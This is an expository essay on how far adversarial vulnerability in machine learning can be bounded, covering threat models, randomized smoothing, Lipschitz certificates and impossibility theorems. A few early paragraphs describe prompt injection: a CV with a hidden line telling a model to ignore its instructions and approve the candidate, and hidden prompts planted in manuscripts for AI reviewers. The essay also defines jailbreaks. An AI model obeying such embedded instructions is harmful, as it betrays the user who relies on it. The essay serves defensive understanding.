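# How Far Adversarial Vulnerability Can Be Bounded, and How Much Defence the Stakes Justify

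## Adversarial inputs, bounds and stakes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a model fail, such as an altered photograph or a crafted prompt. Some researchers reserve the term for small alterations of an ordinary input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition that covers any input supplied by an adversary. The broader definition fits practice better, since most real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small.

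There is no general defence against adversarial inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even resistance to tiny changes in images, the simplest version of the problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Anyone who deploys a model therefore has to ask how much they can prove or measure about its vulnerability, and how much defence its use calls for. The defence needed depends on the stakes, meaning the size and reversibility of the damage a successful attack could do, including damage to people who never used the system.

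### A photograph and a CV

The best-known image case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for a viewer to notice, and the image classifier GoogLeNet switched its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). They computed whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then moved every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increased the error. That amount, 0.007 on the classifier's scale, corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

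Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose an image has 150,000 input values and every weight has magnitude 0.01. Moving each value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total increases it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or about 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Deep networks are not linear, but they seem to behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. When a linear classifier was tested on the simpler task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on attacked ones. These changes were much larger, up to a quarter of the full brightness range per pixel, but people can still read such digits easily.

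An attacker can redirect a language model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a CV or a web page. This is called prompt injection. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack works because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text. It predicts what comes next from all of that text and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

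*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that 18 academic manuscripts online in July 2025 contained hidden instructions to any AI that might review them. The simplest were commands to write something positive. A year later, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning hid their own prompts in every submitted paper and so identified hundreds of referees who were using AI against the rules, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

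A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which are any measures that stop people misusing it, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. The user types a jailbreak to get something the developer has forbidden, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "prompt injection" more broadly in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, and call the hidden-text kind "indirect".

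### What a threat model must specify

Calling a model secure means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats a threat model as a requirement for doing science, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

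The attacker's goal determines which errors matter. A malware author needs a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless one is flagged as malicious. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's internals ("white-box") to only the ability to submit inputs and see answers ("black-box"). Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old rule in cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

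The changes an attacker can make to an input vary more than researchers long assumed. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture crudely, because viewers will put up with it. Malware can be altered only in ways that keep it working. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face scanner. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers needed their changes to be undetectable and found no compelling example, although dozens of papers on defence had assumed something close to this. Their best-known illustration is the stop sign. Researchers have altered stop signs to fool self-driving cars, but an attacker could simply knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

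A threat model should also include computational effort, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists alongside knowledge and constraints. It should also specify who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples and retrain the model on them, but if the defender releases a fixed model first, the attacker can take as long as they like to search it for weaknesses. In spam filtering, attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

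For language models, the "can change" entry sets almost no limit on the attacker. Image researchers could cap the change to each pixel, because replacing a cat with a dog doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, since a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was.

### Four meanings of "bound"

Once there is a threat model, someone can try to bound the vulnerability. The phrase covers four quite different achievements.

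One kind of bound is a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given kind works. For example, a certificate might show that no change below a stated size alters the label of a particular photograph. The guarantee is absolute for the stated set of changes but does not extend beyond it. A person would barely notice a whole picture shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift is large by the usual measures, so a certificate for small changes would not normally cover it. Proofs are also expensive. Vassilev and colleagues note that in aviation and cryptography, where formal verification has a long history, engineers mostly use it where regulations require it. The prospects for language models look poor, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

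A proof can also show the opposite, that some attack must exist. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Such a theorem doesn't establish how long finding the prompt takes or what it costs, which may be what a defender most needs to know. Testing before release is therefore still useful, because it can close off the easy attacks and make the rest take more effort or skill than likely attackers have.

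Vulnerability can also be estimated statistically, usually as an attack success rate, which is the share of targets on which an attack works within a stated number of attempts. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate average performance on ordinary inputs, but not to establish the worst case. Nobody can try every input, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the result, and a better attack next year may raise the figure. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that three follow-up studies showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. A measured success rate is therefore safer to read as a lower bound on the true vulnerability than as an upper bound.

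In the remaining sense, a bound limits the damage a successful attack can do. If a model that reads email from strangers can also make payments, the worst result of a prompt injection is that a stranger makes payments. Without the payment tool, the worst result may be a misleading summary. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce such a limit, and doing so requires no theory of how the attack works.

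### Expected loss

The link between vulnerability and stakes is a short formula:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Each kind of bound applies to either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. A certificate proves that the chance is zero for the attacks it covers, while an existence theorem proves that it is above zero for attackers with enough freedom. Testing estimates the chance, and limits on a model's privileges cap the damage.

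Two systems that each fail on 1% of attacks can have very different expected losses. Suppose the first tags holiday photographs, and pranksters attack it 10,000 times a year. If 100 attacks succeed and each costs ten cents' worth of somebody's time to correct, the expected loss is 10 dollars a year. The second controls a machine whose single failure kills someone, and it faces only 100 attacks a year. The expected number of deaths is one a year, and if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one death in a year is about 63%. If we price a death at 10 million dollars for the sake of the arithmetic, the expected loss is a million times that of the photo service, from a hundredth as many attacks. To reduce that loss to 10 dollars by improving the model alone, the owner would have to cut the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 100 million.

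The formula is cruder than it looks because the number of attempts and the chance of success both change as attackers choose targets that are easy to exploit and offer large rewards. An average also puts a thousand refundable errors on the same scale as one irreversible error.

### Chance faults and deliberate attacks

The failure rate engineers already have from ordinary use is a poor estimate of an attacker's chance of success, because it describes random faults and attackers deliberately search for the weak point.

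In the linear classifier above, choosing the direction of every 0.007 nudge shifted the total by about 10. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, most of the nudges cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03, nearly 400 times smaller. Training on random noise is correspondingly little help against attacks. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network for reading handwritten digits got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Two networks trained on images with random noise got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, while one trained on attacked images got 17.9% wrong.

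Ordinary testing can also miss a rare fault. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary may still find one directly. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial classification task on which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that went wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. If a strong attacker tries to break a system and fails, however, that is good evidence against accidental failure too.

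Security engineers distinguished malicious errors from random ones long before there were deep networks. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare their task to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where errors are merely random. More recently, *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes an environment that "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions". In one of Anderson and Needham's cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while the central computers were busy overnight. It wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding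 machine put a stranger's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the stranger's money. He then taught other criminals to do it. A scratched strip would hardly ever produce that combination, so the bank could not have foreseen the attack from records of ordinary card faults.

The distinction can change which repair is worth making. In *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, Eisenberg and Alderson (2026) consider a small power grid with three possible blackouts: one with a 10% probability that loses 15 megawatt-hours, one with a 5% probability that loses 20, and one with a 0.1% probability that loses 1,000. The operator can afford to eliminate only one.

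| Blackout eliminated | Expected loss (MWh) | Chance of losing 20 MWh or more | Worst case (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.1% | 1,000 |
| Frequent, 15 MWh | 2.0 | 5.1% | 1,000 |
| Less frequent, 20 MWh | 2.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Rare, 1,000 MWh | 2.5 | 5.0% | 20 |

Expected loss favours preventing the frequent blackout, the reliability figure favours preventing the middle one, and the worst case favours preventing the rare one. An attacker who can choose among the three will choose the rare one, and the risk then depends on how often the attacker's attempts succeed, not on that blackout's natural probability of 0.1%. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt carries an expected loss of 100 megawatt-hours, compared with 3.5 for all the chance faults together. Eisenberg and Alderson make a similar point about backup components. Two may almost never fail together by accident, but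 an attacker can still disable both.

The worst case is still not the right assumption everywhere, because some systems have few attackers. Companies often deploy malware detectors that a motivated attacker could fool, in places where attackers have little to gain. Hardening can also make a system worse overall when attackers are rare. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened image classifier is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

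### Matching defence to stakes

Defensive effort should grow with the damage an attacker could cause. If a successful attack would do little damage and be easy to reverse, the owner may leave a known weakness in place and correct errors as they occur. As the possible damage grows, the owner should demand stronger evidence about how often attacks succeed, add safeguards that do not all fail against the same attack, and limit what the model can do if those safeguards fail. The owner should count damage to third parties in full, even though others bear it. If no available defence reduces the remaining risk to a tolerable level, the owner should not use the model for that purpose.

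## Image classifiers with a proved safe radius

A certificate is the strongest evidence an owner can have about a model's resistance to attack, and researchers have developed certificates furthest for image classifiers. A certificate for a photograph has a certified radius, which is the largest change it covers. Researchers usually measure the change by Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 can move one colour value across its whole range, 100 values by a tenth of the range each, or 1,000 values by about 3% each. The alteration that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon moved about 150,000 values by one brightness step (1/255) each, a length of about 1.5.

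### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for any classifier, however large. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the exact radius it supports in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Smoothing classifies a photograph by taking a vote among an existing classifier's answers on noisy copies of it. The computer makes many copies of the photograph, adds fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every colour value in each copy, and runs the existing classifier, called the base classifier, on all of them. The most common label is the answer. The owner chooses the standard deviation of the noise, σ. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a photograph with 150,000 colour values has a length of roughly 190, much larger than an attacker's change of length 1 or 2. An ordinary classifier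 does badly on pictures this noisy, so developers either train the base classifier on noisy pictures or run a noise-removing program on each copy before classifying it.

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a randomly noised copy. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.64 and a p of 0.99 gives about 1.16. The formula cautiously assumes that all the losing votes go to a single rival label. If they are spread over several labels, the true radius is larger.

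The proof bounds how many votes an attacker can change. Changing the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Suppose the base classifier gets 10% of the original cloud wrong. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst place for those errors is beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the shift. To leave 10% of the cloud on the far side, that boundary must lie 1.28σ from the photograph, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. The vote becomes even when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. If the errors lie anywhere else, the attacker needs a shift at least as large.

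This argument depends on the base classifier only through p, so the size and design of the network don't matter. It also shows that the formula can't guarantee a larger radius without further information, because a classifier with exactly that flat boundary would have the same p, and a push slightly longer than R would change its label.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then count that label's votes among 100,000 new copies. A standard statistical bound gives a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence, and that value replaces p in the formula. If the value is one half or less, the procedure abstains. For the same share of votes, more copies give a larger radius. At σ = 0.5, 99 votes out of 100 support only p = 0.91 and a radius of 0.67, while 99,000 out of 100,000 support p = 0.989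 and a radius within 0.02 of the ideal 1.16.

The number of votes limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If p were below 0.001^(1/n), n votes would all agree less than one time in 1,000, so that value is the highest lower bound on p that n votes can support at 99.9% confidence. For 100,000 votes it is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Adding more noise also raises the limit, but it destroys more of the picture and so lowers ordinary accuracy.

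The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider that too high for security-critical uses. They also object that reducing it takes many more noisy copies, which seems overstated. With 100,000 unanimous votes, going from one false certificate in 1,000 to one in a billion lowers the cap on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level.

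In use, the owner sees only the picture that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still helps, because if the radius around the received picture is 0.64 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the classifier would give the original the same label. An attacker can still make the vote so close that the classifier abstains, which may be enough for someone who only wants to disrupt a service. A certificate also doesn't establish that the label is right, since a model that is confidently wrong about a picture can have a certificate for its wrong answer (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

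### Proofs without sampling

Deterministic methods derive the guarantee from the network's weights, so it does not depend on chance. They differ mainly in how much computation they need and how much they restrict the network.

An exact verifier searches for a picture within the stated distance that gets a different label, and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. This is difficult because of the network's ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input could have either sign, the verifier may have to consider both cases. A branch-and-bound verifier starts with a rough bound on the network's output. If that bound isn't enough to decide, it splits one undecided unit into its two cases and bounds each separately. It then drops the cases it has settled and splits the rest again. In the worst case, 30 undecided units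 produce about a billion cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

Exact verification leaves the network unchanged, so it does not itself make the network less accurate or more robust. But developers have had to restrict larger networks to make them verifiable at all. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the limit at about 100,000 units, and only for networks whose training had reduced what they could represent. The method suits small networks better, including some built for aircraft.

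Interval bound propagation takes much less computation. It replaces each colour value with a range and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. At a layer with weights W, it multiplies the midpoints of the ranges by W as usual and the half-widths by the absolute values of W. If the lowest possible score for the chosen label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the picture has a certificate.

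Interval arithmetic can make the ranges too wide because it ignores how units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy a colour value that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so an ordinary network's final ranges are too wide to prove anything. Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods for this kind of training are based on interval bounds.

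Convex relaxation replaces the ranges with tighter shapes, which takes more computation. Training for it can also damage the network. Cohen and colleagues quote the developers of one such method as saying that many of their networks' weights became "identically zero". When Cohen's group applied smoothing to a network of the same small design, it had higher certified accuracy than the convex relaxation network at all but the smallest radii.

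Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If the winning label leads the runner-up by a margin M, the certified radius in ℓ2 distance is

R = M / (√2 × L)

The factor of √2 is needed because the leading score can fall while its rival rises. Once L is known, running the network once gives M and therefore the certificate.

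The simplest bound on L multiplies the constants of the layers, so for an ordinary network it is too large to be useful. Thirty layers that can each double a change give a bound of about a billion. Designers therefore hold each layer's constant to 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. The ordinary network's winning label led by 10.2, but changing the photograph by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34 under the formula.

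The constraint limits what the network can learn and rules out some popular designs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are built from attention layers, which in their standard form have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

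Software can also be faulty when the theorem behind it is valid. The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code of one Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although the researchers could find adversarial inputs within that radius for an even larger share. Some programs also underestimate the Lipschitz constant L, which makes the certified radius too large.

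### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Researchers usually report it on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For ℓ2 changes, smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently lead, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The Lipschitz results below come from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

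| Test set | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy (ℓ2 radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% (0.5), 35.3% (0.75) |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% (0.5), 28.6% (1.0) |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, trained for large radii | 41.0% | 22.4% (1.0) |
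| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% (0.5), 52.4% (1.0), 34.8% (1.5) |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 37.4% (1.0), 24.0% (2.0) |

The Lipschitz figures are the best that Hu and colleagues report for deterministic ℓ2 certificates. They trained their CIFAR-10 network partly on synthetic images. A smaller version trained without them reached 85.0% ordinary accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. The smoothing figures use an off-the-shelf noise remover and classifier. Further training improves the CIFAR-10 results, so smoothing can do better on CIFAR-10 than these figures show.

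On ImageNet, smoothing leads at radius 1, with 52.4% certified accuracy against 22.4%, and keeps much more of the ordinary accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported 37% certified and 57% ordinary accuracy at the same radius. Most of the improvement since then appears to come from better noise removers and classifiers, because the certification formula has not changed.

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid choosing between small and large radii by picking a noise level for each picture. On ImageNet, their method gets 48.0% at radius 1, less than a fixed σ = 0.5, but 17.0% at radius 2, where the fixed version gets 0%. The fixed version fails there because they used 10,000 noisy copies, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Small differences between smoothing methods deserve some caution, since Hu and colleagues note that most tests use at most 1,000 pictures. With 1,000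 pictures, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

These numbers are still low for a classifier in everyday use. Undefended models reach about 90% accuracy on ImageNet and over 99% on CIFAR-10. At radius 1.5, roughly the length of the panda alteration, the best ImageNet result in the table covers only about a third of the pictures.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation for every certificate. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation for certifying all 50,000 test pictures this way at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Classifying a picture without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. The classifier abstained on 12% of pictures at that setting, and on 1% with 10,000 copies.

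*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast and much higher accuracy for ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes. The method replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation. Its results are strict certificates only if the proof also accounts for the approximation's error.

A Lipschitz network needs only one run to certify a prediction, so most of its computation goes into training. The largest ImageNet model built by Hu and colleagues has two billion parameters, and each pass through the training images takes about 18 minutes on eight H100 processors. Doubling the model from one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by only 1.3 percentage points. Adding data seems to help more, since Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set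 adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

### Where certificates stop

A good certified radius under one distance measure can be a poor one under another. Much research on attacks limits the largest change to any single colour value, a measure written ℓ∞. A typical limit is 8/255, according to Rando and colleagues. If an attacker changes all d values in a picture by that amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √d. That is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, and about 12 for an ImageNet picture, with 150,000. Under the 3.8σ cap, covering a length of 12 would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

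Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that a different kind of noise would not solve this. Their result covers noise drawn independently for each value from the same distribution, which includes most of the usual choices. The largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify with such noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, if σ and the vote shares stay the same. More generally, for ℓp distances with p above 2, it shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. For ℓ2 the exponent is zero, so there is no such loss.

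The condition that σ stays the same matters because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, a higher-resolution version of a picture can tolerate more noise. If each side has twice as many pixels, averaging blocks of four halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding more of the original detail. The larger σ offsets the loss when the extra values come only from higher resolution, but not when the classifier needs the fine detail, because averaging removes that too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes smoothing in a lower-dimensional space instead, but its guarantee is also for ℓ2 distance, and converting it to ℓ∞ still means dividing by √d. Kumar and colleagues' result applies only to smoothing, but other theorems limit every classifier.

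A slight turn of an object, like a one-pixel sideways shift, is a large change by any of these measures. Researchers can certify robustness to some such changes separately. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotation, translation and other transformations. Each version covers only the transformations its designers specified, so a certificate for rotating a flat picture does not cover a photograph of the object from another side. Someone re-filming a boxing match can combine cropping, glare and a tilted camera, and a certificate for only one of these changes would not cover the combination.

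Rewording a request to a language model raises the same difficulty. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method for text that measures distance by the number of edits and certifies that a few edits cannot change a classifier's label. But asking for the same thing in entirely different words may take dozens of edits. Certificates for prompts therefore cover only particular kinds of change, such as a limited amount of added text.

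## Theorems that limit every classifier

Better training and more computation have raised certified accuracy, but several theorems show that, on certain kinds of data, every classifier is vulnerable to small changes to its input, regardless of its design or training. Each theorem depends on assumptions about how the data are distributed, and photographs may not satisfy them.

### Two concentric spheres

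*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that researchers still call "Adversarial Spheres", the paper's original title. The team trained classifiers to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre in 500-dimensional space, and their radii were 1 and 1.3. The task is trivial for anyone who knows the rule, because the answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

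A network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points and then made no errors on 20 million new ones. Researchers then searched for errors deliberately, starting from random points on the inner sphere and moving only along its surface so that the right answer never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18, which is very short given that the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point therefore had an error nearby, even though errors were too rare to appear in the random tests.

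Gilmer and colleagues prove that for any classifier that gets a share m of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. With 500 coordinates and one error in 10 million points, the limit is about 0.23. To double it, a developer would have to cut the error rate to roughly one in 10²⁵. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and all came close to the limit for as long as they made enough errors to measure.

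The theorem does not limit a classifier that makes no errors. One of the three designs squares its hidden values, which suits a task about distances. After training on 50 million points, it had learned the rule perfectly. After only one million, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range required for a perfect classifier, so it would still misclassify some points.

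*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies almost every point correctly, attacked or not, from a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, two on different spheres about 1.64, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking every pair of points separated by no more than a distance slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the inner sphere and leaves the outer points isolated. This shows that the geometry did not force the networks to make errors, although it made their errors dangerous.

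### Why a rare error is a nearby error

The general argument is easiest to follow for Gaussian data, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a classifier gets a share m of inputs wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of inputs within Euclidean distance e of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + e)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

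The inequality rests on the same worst case as the proof for randomized smoothing, in which all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary. If the errors are the inputs whose first coordinate is below a, and they make up a share m of the data, then a = Φ⁻¹(m). The inputs within e of an error are those whose first coordinate is below a + e, which make up a share Φ(a + e). Any other arrangement of errors of the same share leaves at least as many inputs within e of an error.

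With an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so a change of length 2.33 reaches an error from Φ(0), or half, of all inputs. A change of length 4.65 reaches an error from 99% of them. If inputs have 3,072 coordinates, as CIFAR-10 pictures do, a typical input has a length of about √3,072, or 55, so a change of 2.33 is only 4% of that length. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises the distance for half the inputs from 2.33 to 4.75.

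The number of dimensions matters only because inputs with more dimensions are typically longer. A change of length 2.33 is longer than most inputs in two dimensions, but only 0.6% of a typical input's length in 150,000 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change of that length typically moves an input only about 0.04 towards or away from the boundary.

A similar result holds for inputs made of n random bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping on the order of √n bits. For 3,072 bits, about 65 flips are enough.

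### Limits on classifiers that make no errors

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between limits that follow from a classifier's ordinary errors and limits that apply even to a classifier that makes none. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, gives a simple example of the second kind. Points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, and the right label depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive or negative. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and a typical point is about 1/√n from the boundary, or 0.018 for 3,072 coordinates. Even a classifier that uses the correct rule will change its answer when a point moves that short distance across the boundary.

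But the correct answer changes too, so the classifier has not made a mistake. This objection also applies to the more general theorems, because they count any change of label as a success for the attacker.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, study pictures whose values each lie between 0 and 1. Together, all possible pictures form a cube with one dimension per value. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, then a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of another label, with probability at least

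1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The other labels cover at least half the cube, and in high dimensions almost every point is close to any region that large. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough to change the label of 99.97% of pictures. By comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the classifier labels every point. It may not apply to one that can return "don't know", although an attacker can then push pictures into the "don't know" region. The theorem also guarantees little when U is very large, which seems likely for photographs. For example, if every colour value in a class's pictures stays within one half of its range, the class fills at most 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula then guarantees nothing until ε is about 18, a third of the diagonal.

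Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that U is unknown for real images, but their experiments suggest that it matters more than the number of pixels. They prove that enlarging handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones raises the limit in exact proportion to the length of the picture, so the larger digits are no easier to attack in principle. A classifier for digits enlarged to 3,136 values was much more robust than one for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures, which are less tightly confined to a small part of the cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also finds that the earlier theorems leave the role of dimension unsettled, and cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is sufficiently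 localized.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids the question of density by assuming that pictures come from a smooth generator, a program that turns d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. Smooth here means that moving the numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most L × t. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, applying the Gaussian inequality to the random numbers shows that at least 83% of pictures are within 2L of one with a different label. If the pictures are scaled to have a typical length of about √d, this distance is small compared with that length whenever L is much less than √d.

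The altered pictures come from the same generator as the originals, so they are just as realistic. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that usually agree must share many adversarial changes. This helps explain why an attack developed on one model often works on another.

### The best possible accuracy under attack

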